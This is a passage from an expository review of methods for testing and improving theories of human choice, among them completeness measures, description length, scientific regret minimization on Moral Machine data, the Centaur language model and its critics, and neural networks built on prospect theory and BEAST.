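Completeness and restrictiveness are both calculated from the best-fitting version of a formula. But economists who believe prospect theory also have views on its parameters, for example that γ is well below one. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, treats these views as part of the theory. Her measure, probabilistic completeness, replaces the fitted theory's error with the theory's average error when its parameters are drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution can come from earlier studies, and she fits nothing to the test data.

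In town A of the loan example, suppose earlier studies make β = 0.4 and β = 0.6 equally likely. Either value gives an error of 0.14 instead of 0.125, so probabilistic completeness is (0.25 − 0.14)/0.125 = 88%, while fitted completeness is 100%. Probabilistic completeness cannot exceed fitted completeness, and the gap measures how much of a theory's success depends on fitting it to the data.

Einsiedler applied the measure to the Zurich lotteries over gains, with parameter distributions based on a meta-analysis. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85%, and disappointment aversion 3%. Each percentage is relative to that theory's own fitted completeness, so the 85% doesn't mean that expected utility predicted better than prospect theory.

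She also divides restrictiveness into what the formula rules out and what the parameter distribution rules out. The formulas exclude little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter values from earlier studies exclude most of what the formulas allow. When only the formulas are considered, prospect theory is more complete and disappointment aversion is more restrictive. With the parameter distributions included, the two are about equally restrictive and prospect theory is far more complete. The flexibility of prospect theory's formula is therefore less of an objection to the theory as economists use it. However, the distributions fit losses less well than gains.

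### Theories as compressed data

Completeness and restrictiveness often favour different theories, and neither measure says how to trade one against the other. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in one number. He treats a theory as a code for describing data, and prefers the theory that gives the shortest description:

description length = −log(likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version) + complexity

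To compute the complexity term, the researcher finds the highest probability that any version of the theory gives to each data set that could have occurred, adds these probabilities, and takes the logarithm of the sum. A theory that can fit many different data sets has a large sum and therefore receives a large penalty.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. A theory that the coin is fair gives each of the four possible results a probability of 0.25. These add up to 1, so the complexity is log 1 = 0. A theory with an adjustable chance of heads can give two heads or two tails a probability of 1, and each mixed result at most 0.25. These maximum probabilities add up to 2.5, so the complexity is log 2.5 = 0.92 (using natural logarithms). The adjustable theory gives the shorter description if the result is two heads (0.92 against 1.39), but the fair-coin theory does if the result is one of each (1.39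 against 2.30).

Cueva's main simulation compares expected utility with the dual theory of choice, which distorts probabilities instead of the value of money. Both have two parameters, but description length gives expected utility a complexity penalty of 1.88 and the dual theory 5.12. He generated 10,000 data sets from each theory and recorded how often several criteria picked the right one. When the dual theory was true, all of them chose it about 99% of the time. When expected utility was true, AIC and BIC, which count parameters, chose it only 48% of the time, cross-validation 68%, and description length 99%. Cross-validation did worse than description length because the data barely determined the parameters of expected utility. This made expected utility's predictions unstable, so the dual theory often predicted better. Completeness relies on the same cross-validated errors, so it may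 have the same problem.

On the Zurich lotteries, simpler models that distort probabilities have shorter description lengths than the fuller versions of prospect theory. This fits the finding that γ accounts for most of the improvement in prediction. However, Cueva's method requires the researcher to make assumptions about how people's answers scatter around a theory's predictions, whereas completeness needs only the predictions and a measure of error.

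## New experiments: using a predictor's disagreements to improve an interpretable model

A completeness score shows how much of the predictable variation a theory misses, but not in which cases. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a way to find those cases using a black-box predictor. The researcher lists the cases where the predictor and the interpretable model differ most, adds any pattern in those cases to the interpretable model, and repeats this until the two predict about equally well.

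"Regret" is a machine-learning term for the loss that a better choice would have avoided. Using it means counting only errors in cases where someone could have predicted the outcome.

### Why the largest errors are poor clues

Statisticians have long improved models by studying residuals, the gaps between a model's predictions and the data. Let f be the true function, g the interpretable model, and y = f(x) + ε a response with noise variance σ². The average squared residual is then

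E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term is the model's misfit, which the researcher wants to find. The second is noise, and a researcher who starts with the largest residuals mostly finds noise when the data set is large. With normally distributed noise of variance 0.20, the largest deviation is typically about 1.2 among 100 cases and about 2.2 among a million. If the model is never wrong by more than 0.5, adding cases doesn't raise that limit, so noise increasingly determines which residuals are largest.

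Now replace the data by the predictions f̂ of a black box. Agrawal and colleagues call the gaps between f̂ and g smoothed residuals. Their average square is

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

The noise has gone, but the predictor's own error has come in, along with a term for any relation between the two models' errors. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the smoothed residuals are the better guide when

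2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ²

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, the first term is zero and the predictor's squared error only has to be smaller than the noise variance. Suppose the squared misfit is 0.04, the predictor's squared error is 0.01, and the noise variance is 0.20, which is about right for a yes/no question to which 72% of people answer yes.

| | Raw residuals | Smoothed residuals |
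|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Noise or predictor error | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Share due to misfit | one sixth | four fifths |
| Correlation with the true misfit | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Predictors improve with more data while the noise stays the same, so the condition should hold once the data set is large enough. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line and a neural network to noisy data from a wavy curve. The smoothed residuals became the better guide once the network's error fell below the noise. With real data nobody knows f, so as a rule of thumb they start using the smoothed residuals when the predictor does better than the interpretable model on held-out data.

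### The Moral Machine

Their main example is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a driverless car should kill when it must kill one. It collected roughly forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

In their interpretable model, each group has a value

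v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group (there are twenty types, such as girl, female doctor or dog) and uᵢ is the worth of one such character. Each fₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. The first version had two principles, a penalty if saving the group required the car to swerve and a penalty if the group was crossing illegally. The probability that a person saves the left group is

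e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

so a group worth one unit more than the other is saved 73% of the time. This is a logistic regression with 22 coefficients. The black box was a neural network with 42 inputs, three layers of 32 units and more than three thousand weights. The choice model predicted better when both had little data, and the network overtook it as the data grew.

The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the four people, while the choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, and in each one between 11% and 26% of participants had killed the people. A researcher who trusted the raw residual would have tried to explain a nonexistent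 preference for saving the animals.

Sampling error can't explain this. If the true share were 17%, the share among 649 answers would almost never be more than five points away from it. A recording fault, or somebody submitting the same answer many times, seems more likely. The derivation assumes independent random noise, so it doesn't strictly cover such a case. The network helped because it learned from all the similar dilemmas at once. But it would also smooth away a real exception, so checking the 44 neighbouring dilemmas was an important part of the argument.

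In all five dilemmas with the largest smoothed residuals, the car had to hit either a person crossing illegally or an animal crossing legally. The choice model predicted that 64–75% of participants would choose to kill the person, the network predicted 22–33%, and the actual figures were 20–37%. The choice model was wrong because its combined penalties for swerving and crossing illegally outweighed the difference in worth it assigned to a person and an animal. The remedy was a new principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. Another group of large disagreements led to a principle favouring the young over the old.

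Those two contrasts were among six that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas, and Agrawal and colleagues added all six in the first round. The other four therefore came from knowledge of the experiment, not from the residuals. In the second round, they added contrasts that the designers had not planned, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people. In the third and fourth rounds, they combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

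| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Choice model, two principles | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| After round 1 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| After round 2 | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| After round 3 | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| After round 4 | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

The gain of 1.2 percentage points is small because the initial choice model already achieved 96% of the network's improvement over guessing. The exercise was therefore useful mainly for the terms it found.

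Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more conventional search. They started with all two-way and three-way interactions, 1,562 terms in total, and repeatedly dropped those that were not clearly different from zero. The 181 remaining terms gave an accuracy of 0.758, below that of the first round. No three-way interaction can express a principle such as "humans before animals", because it depends on all twenty character types together.

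Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable, which seems too strong. It has 211 weights, and many of them overlap. For example, the weight for humans against animals (1.034) equals, up to rounding, the weight for a car heading towards the humans (0.828) minus the weight for a car heading towards the animals (−0.207). The same relation holds for the other contrasts, which suggests that the three terms are redundant and that the data determine only their combined effect. A reader can work out what the model predicts for a given dilemma, but shouldn't interpret a single weight by itself.

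### Three preregistered experiments

The rounds of revision also produced specific claims about moral judgment. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them on new participants from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, after registering their predictions and sample size. They recruited 2,086 people and planned to analyse 1,956 after excluding those who failed attention checks.

The first claim was that people deny criminals the protection they give other humans. Participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

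The second claim was that people excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. If so, people should treat groups of children with and without an adult differently when the children cross illegally, and alike otherwise.

The third prediction concerned crossings without a signal, where nobody can tell who is at fault. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants should save that person at a rate halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for a man or a large person, the rate should be well below that halfway point. In the new data, 14% of participants saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with a halfway point of 25%. For a woman, the rate was 55%, not significantly different from the halfway point of 50%.

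| Experiment | Predicted differences that appeared | Predicted absences of a difference that held |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals against dogs | 18 of 18 | none predicted |
| Children with and without an adult | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Crossings without a signal | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Of the 26 predicted differences, 25 appeared, and 11 of the 12 comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. Finding no difference is weaker evidence because a test can miss a small one, though the samples were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting effects of the size seen on the website.

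In the second experiment, the published figures show an effect in the opposite direction from the website data, which the count doesn't reveal. On the website, people saved illegally crossing children less often when an adult was with them, for example 52% of the time with an adult and 64% without. In the new experiment, participants saved the group with the adult more often, 71% against 64%, and the other three comparisons of this kind show the same reversal. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect changed direction. The significance test ignores direction, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

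New experiments are necessary because Agrawal and colleagues picked the claims from long lists of dilemmas, so a significance test on the same decisions would be too lenient. A network may also learn quirks of one data set, and they mention medical-image networks that relied on clues about which hospital took the image. A new sample removes the quirks of the old one, but it doesn't show that people would act this way outside a cartoon dilemma.

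### Where the comparison breaks down

The condition for preferring smoothed residuals can hold even when the raw residuals track the true misfit better. Suppose the predictor repeats 90% of each of the model's errors and adds unrelated errors with a variance of 0.005. With a misfit of 0.04 and noise of 0.20 as before, the predictor is slightly more accurate than the model (0.037 against 0.040) and the condition holds easily. However, the smoothed residuals have a correlation of only 0.27 with the true misfit, compared with 0.41 for the raw residuals. If the predictor is identical to the model, the condition still holds even though there are no disagreements to study. The result is reliable when the two models' errors are roughly unrelated, and less reliable the more alike the models are.

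Shared errors more often come from variables that both models lack. The network and the choice model both received the characters, the signal and the position of the car, but nothing about the person answering. If people from different countries disagreed about whom to save, both models could predict the average answer perfectly, and comparing them would not reveal the differences between countries.

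Researchers also choose the new terms. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a psychologist can reject a pattern that looks like an artefact and connect the others with earlier research. But another psychologist could choose different terms after seeing the same list, and with model multiplicity several sets of terms may fit equally well. The method also keeps the form of the original model. If people don't add up the worth of the characters, adding terms won't correct that form, and Agrawal and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

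The researchers stopped when the overall scores of the choice model and the network were as close as they could get them. Individual predictions still differed a good deal. For one dilemma in the fourth round's list of largest disagreements, the choice model predicted 56% and the network 28%, and the data were closer to the network's prediction. The network was also small, and a better one might have outscored the choice model again. Equal overall scores show only that this network can't help improve the choice model's average accuracy any further.

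Some interpretable models are also hard to find by computer, even when an accurate predictor is easy to obtain. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, consider the rule that somebody buys a car if it has at least b attributes from a certain list, such as being electric, white or cheap. If the attributes may have any weights, an algorithm can quickly find weights that fit the choices perfectly, provided such weights exist. But finding a perfect rule is NP-hard when every weight must be 0 or 1, so that an attribute is either on the list or not. This means that probably no method is fast in all cases. The difficulty matters mainly for problems with many variables, because with twenty attributes a computer can still try all of the roughly one million lists.

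### Theories of games, gambles and judges

Economists independently developed a similar procedure. Liang reviews a 2019 study in which she and Drew Fudenberg predicted first moves in games. An algorithm predicted better than the theory that players choose the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, so Liang and Fudenberg examined the games that the algorithm got right and the theory got wrong. In these games, people avoided risky actions, even ones with a higher average payoff. With risk aversion added, the theory predicted as well as the algorithm, and it continued to predict well in games that other researchers ran later.

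Fudenberg and Liang also trained an algorithm to predict how accurate the theory would be on a given game, and used it to pick new games on which they expected the theory to fail. When people played these games, the theory did predict their moves badly, and the moves followed a regular pattern that another model explained better.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan search for counterexamples to expected utility theory in a related way. Their procedure changes lotteries step by step in directions that hardly alter the theory's predictions but substantially alter what people choose. It rediscovered the Allais paradox, in which people reverse their preference between two lotteries after an identical change to both, and found violations that nobody had described. In new experiments, people violated the theory on the generated lotteries. These experiments could have refuted the algorithm's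 hypotheses, so they provide stronger evidence than another fit to old data.

When the explanatory variables are images, even finding the pattern is hard. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan studied how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial, using an algorithm that predicts the decision from the defendant's mugshot. A second algorithm altered synthetic faces to change the predicted chance of detention. People had to name what had changed, so they were shown pairs of these faces and described the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan learned from these descriptions that judges more often release defendants who look well-groomed or have heavy faces.

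*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a 2023 study that trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game 4-in-a-row. The networks revealed systematic failures, undetectable from the raw data alone, in a model of how people search for good moves.

### Centaur as a ready-made predictor

All these studies needed a large data set for each kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They continued training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on text transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

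Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to revise a model of an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Each participant repeatedly chose between two products, knowing which of four experts of differing reliability had approved each one. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more approvals and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this explanation into a formula and compared it with Centaur by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

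The size of that gap is doubtful. If the score is an average over participants who each made 96 decisions, random guessing would score about 133. But the direction of the disagreements was informative. Binz and colleagues inspected the ten decisions with the largest differences and found that people had chosen the product with fewer approvals, one of them from a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule by a weighted average. A product's value became the sum of its approvals, where each expert's approval counts

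σ · t + (1 − σ) · 1

with t equal to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the most to the least reliable expert, and σ between 0 and 1 for each person. Say that only the best expert approves product A, and the two worst experts approve product B. The strict rule always predicts B. The new model gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2 − 1.625σ, so it predicts A for anyone with σ above 0.62. Its AIC was 71.7, level with Centaur.

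Binz and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people combine two rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted evidence. The formula doesn't distinguish these accounts, because it is a weighted sum in which each person has their own weights. The comparison is evidence only against the version of weighted adding that uses the experts' stated reliabilities as fixed weights. Binz and colleagues also used the same participants to find the pattern and to score the final model, and the case study includes no new experiment.

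### Does Centaur respond to the task?

Critics soon questioned the source of Centaur's accuracy. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that much of its advantage comes from regularities in a person's sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and that it beat specialised models even when the prompt contained no task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks. When they removed the instructions or replaced them with one to always answer J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When the prompt contained only the earlier choices, it beat them on two. But it did best with the original prompts, so it does use some of the task information.

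Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur act as the participant. In a task where the better option changes midway, some of its runs never adapted. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people better. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) makes the conceptual objection that a successful prediction doesn't amount to an explanation.

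The last objection is weaker when Centaur is used only to find flaws in the interpretable model, because the explanation still comes from that model. The shortcut matters more, because if Centaur predicts a choice from the choices before it, its advantage over a theory of the task may come from participants' habits. A researcher who studies the disagreements could then spend months looking for a feature of the products that isn't there. This probably didn't happen in the case study, because the revised model matched Centaur using only the ratings on the current trial.

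Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same transcripts and removed parts of the prompts in about thirty experiments. Hiding the content of the stimuli and the feedback eliminated 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the earlier choices alone can't explain their accuracy. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. On unfamiliar experiments, the range of the models' errors was almost nine times as wide. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a model gives a trustworthy benchmark for the kinds of experiment in its training data, but that the benchmark is unvalidated for other kinds.

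### Language models that write the revisions

Agrawal and colleagues had hoped that someone would automate the step from residuals to new terms. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B, a language model that reasons in text, for this step. They returned to the task with four experts and wrote the interpretable model as a short computer program. In each round, they fitted the program to every participant, collected the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than the program did, and gave Qwen3 the program and those choices and asked it for an improved version.

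After five rounds the average AIC was 80.7. The best program reached 71.7, against Centaur's 72.5, but it was picked from thirty runs scored on the same participants, so the average is the fairer figure. The programs often gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which is close to what Binz's team had found by hand. Liang worries that language models' explanations may stay within what is already known, because the models learned from the existing literature.

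In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested that worry directly. Their system, AutoCog, starts with two theories written as programs. Language models design an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, the system recruits participants online, and a language model rewrites the theory that did worse. To see whether AutoCog could find an unfamiliar answer, they had it study simulated participants who followed odd strategies. In five rounds, it recovered four of these strategies, including always alternating and trusting the worst expert. Two others, including going against the majority, needed up to twenty rounds. AutoCog's accuracy fell when the simulated participants often answered at random.

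AutoCog ran ten experiments on 250 human participants over five rounds. The best theory's typical error in predicting the share of people who choose an option fell from about 30 percentage points to about 10. According to one theory from the project, choices become less sensitive to a rating as the rating gets higher. Jagadish and colleagues derived distinctive predictions from this theory and confirmed them in a preregistered study with new participants. AutoCog works directly from the data rather than comparing its theories with a black-box predictor, and it avoids much of the noise by averaging over participants who saw the same options.

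Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) later combined the two approaches in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, running AutoCog for 25 rounds with Centaur in place of the participants. They then tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with people. The better theory had a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the older theories at the start of the search and about 13 for theories that AutoCog had developed from those same ten experiments.

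They explain that a simulator used this way only has to get right the differences that separate one theory from another. They acknowledge that Centaur's mistakes could enter the theories, and that AutoCog's comparison of theories can't detect this. The risk grows when the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data, and they recommend switching to human participants in those cases.

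## Large-scale experiments: building a theory into a neural network

A theory often specifies how quantities combine but not the shape of every curve involved. Prospect theory, for example, leaves open the shapes of its curves for money and for probability. Fudenberg and colleagues had to choose formulas for both before they could score the theory on the Zurich lotteries, and a poor formula would have made the theory look worse. With enough data, a researcher can instead let a neural network learn the curves and keep only the theory's rule for combining them.

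The simplest case is expected utility theory. It values a gamble with payoffs x and probabilities p at

V = Σ u(x)·p

where u is the subjective value of a sum of money. The researcher learns u from people's choices between two gambles, A and B:

1. A small network takes a single payoff x and returns a single number, u(x). The same network handles every payoff in both gambles.
2. The researcher multiplies each u(x) by its probability and adds up the products, which gives V(A) and V(B).
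3. The predicted share of people who choose A is e^(ηV(A)) / (e^(ηV(A)) + e^(ηV(B))). The number η measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value.
4. Training adjusts η and the weights of the network to bring the predicted shares closer to the real ones.

Training works because every step in the model is a smooth calculation, so the computer can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the error. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, call such a model a differentiable decision theory.

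The weights inside u are as unreadable as those of any network. But u has only one input and one output, so a plot of u(x) against x shows everything the network does, and the plot has a meaning because of where u stands in the equation. Only its shape is meaningful, since doubling u and halving η would leave every prediction the same. Prospect theory adds a second small network π for the probabilities:

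V = Σ u(x)·π(p)

### From expected value to an unconstrained network

Networks need many examples, and the largest earlier data set on risky choice had fewer than 300 pairs of gambles. Peterson and colleagues collected choices for 9,831 pairs. They fitted each model to about 9,000 pairs and measured its error on about 1,000 others.

Peterson and colleagues arranged theories in classes, where each class contains the simpler ones as special cases. If a larger class predicts unseen choices better than a smaller one, the extra assumption in the smaller class lowers its accuracy. The table gives the share of unseen pairs for which the model predicted the majority's choice. They report this share for three of the classes and otherwise compare mean squared errors.

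| Class | Value of gamble A | What the class allows | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ x·p | Nothing subjective | — |
| Expected utility | Σ u(x)·p | Subjective value of money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Σ u(x)·π(p) | Subjective probabilities as well | 82.33% |
| Value-based | f(all payoffs and probabilities of A) | Any rule for valuing one gamble by itself | — |
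| Context-dependent | No separate value | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

The learned u curve flattens as amounts grow and differs for gains and losses, as economists had proposed. It predicted better than any of their formulas, even when the network was trained on only a quarter of the data. The learned π curve overweights medium to low probabilities, though much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the smaller overweighting partly to their wider range of gambles.

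Cumulative prospect theory, the more popular modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original with small samples of the usual size and slightly worse with the full data. Unlike the original, it can't predict that people will choose a plainly worse gamble.

Going from prospect theory to the value-based class improved the predictions more than going from expected utility to prospect theory had. The largest improvement came from letting the prediction depend on both gambles together. If 70% of people choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, a value-based model with the choice rule above must predict that 84% choose A over C. The unconstrained network can predict any share, including a majority for C.

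Peterson and colleagues conclude that the value of a gamble depends on the alternative. The same comparison would also fit if people value gambles the same way every time but choose more erratically, with a smaller η, when two gambles are hard to compare. In a model with a fixed η, halving the consistency of choice looks exactly like halving u, so it would show up as a change in how people value money.

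The percentages also make the differences look small. Prospect theory and the unconstrained network differ on about 25 of 1,000 pairs, and some of the remaining error is sampling noise. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which analyses an earlier version of these data, reports an average of 16 participants per pair. If 55% of the population prefers A, a sample of 16 people who each choose once will show a majority for B about a quarter of the time. Squared error is the better measure, because counting majorities also treats a prediction of 51% like one of 99%.

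Peterson and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with new participants on 1,000 pairs of gambles and got similar results. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines whether networks trained on such data also learn peculiarities of the data set.

### The mixture model

The unconstrained network predicts best but offers little psychological insight. To find out which part of the context mattered, Peterson and colleagues returned to the form of prospect theory and let its two curves, u and π, depend on other features of the problem. Predictions improved only marginally when u depended on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved a great deal when it depended on the payoffs of both gambles. Letting π depend on the probabilities of both gambles added little.

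They also looked for the kinds of problems where the classic theories and the network differed most, much as in scientific regret minimization. One kind involved dominated gambles, where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. The other kind was a choice between a likely loss and a highly uncertain gamble.

They then built a model with two curves for money and two for probability:

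V(A) = Σ [w·u₁(x) + (1 − w)·u₂(x)] · [z·π₁(p) + (1 − z)·π₂(p)]

The mixture weights w and z lie between 0 and 1. Two networks compute them from both gambles, so the weights can differ between problems. When one gamble dominates the other, the model skips the formula and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. It also learns this share from the data.

Suppose people choose between getting nothing for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 50% chance of losing $100. Suppose also that u₁ counts each dollar as 1, u₂ counts lost dollars double, and the model does not distort the probabilities. With w = 1, the gamble is worth 0 and people are indifferent. With w = 0, it is worth 0.5·100 − 0.5·200 = −50, and most people refuse. With w = 0.5, it is worth −25.

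The model predicted 84.15% of majority choices. It matched the unconstrained network's squared error with less data. After it was fine-tuned to individual participants, its mean squared error on their unseen choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula of prospect theory.

The learned curves closely resemble those of classic theories, although nobody had imposed their shapes. One money curve is symmetric for gains and losses, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other overweights small probabilities. The model is therefore close to expected utility at one extreme of the mixture weights and close to prospect theory at the other.

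A reader can plot the four curves and look up w and z for any problem, but the rule that sets these weights is still inside two networks. Peterson and colleagues summarised the rule by finding which features best predict the weights. For the money curves these were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of the payoffs, and for the probability curves they were the smallest payoff and the number of losses. These features are correlated, because a gamble with a very low smallest payoff usually has losses and a large spread, so the ranking has the usual weaknesses of importance scores for correlated variables. A version whose networks received only the payoffs did about as well, which narrows down what the rule depends on.

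The data can determine the two curves precisely only if the mixture weight w comes close to both 0 and 1. If w stayed between 0.25 and 0.75, for example, the model could make identical predictions with two less distinct curves and a w that ranged from 0 to 1. In the plots of Peterson and colleagues, the problems that use each curve form separate clusters, which suggests that w does come close to 0 and 1.

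Peterson and colleagues motivate the model with the idea that people use different strategies for different problems. The formula is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a weighted average of two money curves is itself a money curve. The main data are also the shares of people making each choice, so w = 0.5 on a problem could mean that everybody is moderately averse to losses or that half of the people are strongly averse to them.

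Reichman and colleagues, who all worked on the 2021 study, reason that a theory whose assumptions match what an unconstrained network has found will predict as well as the network and need less data. The mixture model does both. This supports but doesn't prove that its assumptions match what the network found, since a model with different assumptions could do both too.

### Using a theory to help the predictor

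In the mixture model, networks fill gaps in a theory. Other researchers start with a predictor and use a theory to make up for scarce data. Most of them use BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools), a model that Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. In BEAST, a person chooses gamble A if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of the expected value, and e is random noise. ST is the average payoff in a few imagined draws. The draws follow tendencies such as expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, looking only at whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret.

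**Pretraining.** Bourgin and colleagues turned BEAST into a starting point for a network:

1. Generate tens of thousands of new pairs of gambles and calculate BEAST's prediction for each.
2. Train a network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Continue training on the few available human choices, in very small steps, so that the network keeps most of what it took from BEAST.

They call the result a cognitive model prior. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, on the test problems from two public competitions to predict choices between gambles.

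| Model | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no theory | 7.39 | — |
| Random forest, no theory | 6.13 | — |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Random forest with features based on BEAST | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Winner of the competition | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.48 |

For 2015, the network without theory typically mispredicted the share of people choosing a gamble by 27 percentage points, compared with 7 points for the pretrained network.

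Such small test sets make the exact ranking uncertain. When Bourgin and colleagues drew samples of 210 problems from their collection of 13,006, BEAST's error varied a good deal from sample to sample. They used the full collection to measure how much the theory helps as training data increases. With 1% of the training data, about 100 problems, the error was 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without. With half of the data, pretraining reduced the error by only 0.0003. With all of it, the error was 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without, so the network could learn nearly everything BEAST offered from the human choices alone.

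Pretraining doesn't make the network any easier to interpret, because nobody can identify which part of the final weights came from BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some interpretability for accuracy.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which entrants could combine theory and data as they liked. They had data on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. In each problem, people chose 25 times between the same two gambles and saw the outcomes starting with the sixth choice.

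The winner used boosted trees whose inputs were the numbers that describe the gambles, 13 features based on the mechanisms in BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction. Plonsky and colleagues call a single tendency, such as loss aversion, an insight, and the prediction of a complete model a foresight. Removing either kind of feature made the trees' predictions worse.

Accuracy here is the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. The second-placed entry, a purely psychological model based on BEAST, scored 22.7, and the difference was not significant. The only entry without behavioural theory came 16th of 20, with 15.2.

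Other theories also predicted better as features in a random forest than alone. On 48 problems without feedback, using a theory's prediction as a feature lowered the mean squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0092 for BEAST, from 0.0198 to 0.0190 for a version of cumulative prospect theory with random choice, and from 0.238 to 0.038 for the priority heuristic, a simple rule of thumb.

But a theory can be false and still provide a useful feature. Plonsky and colleagues point out that a tree would gain just as much from a theory that always predicted the opposite of BEAST, because the tree can learn to reverse it. The theory only has to separate problems that lead to different choices.

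They also suggest that BEAST's main mechanisms, expected value and the chance of regret, drive nearly all of the winning model's predictions, because those predictions have a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. This is fair as a rough description. However, BEAST accounts linearly for only 93% of the variation in the winner's predictions, and any improvement on BEAST has to come from the difference between the two sets of predictions. The explanation therefore leaves out what the trees added to the theory.

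The later article *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning model also beat dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data, on two large data sets. This need not conflict with the vanishing advantage that Bourgin and colleagues found, because the two methods use the theory differently. Pretraining affects only the network's starting weights, while the trees receive BEAST's prediction for every new problem.

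The advantage also depends on whether the gambles are described in words or numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried both methods on gambles described in words, pretraining on 20,000 choices labelled by BEAST and using a language model to extract BEAST-inspired features. Models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models with it, although combining theory with machine learning still worked best for gambles described by numbers.

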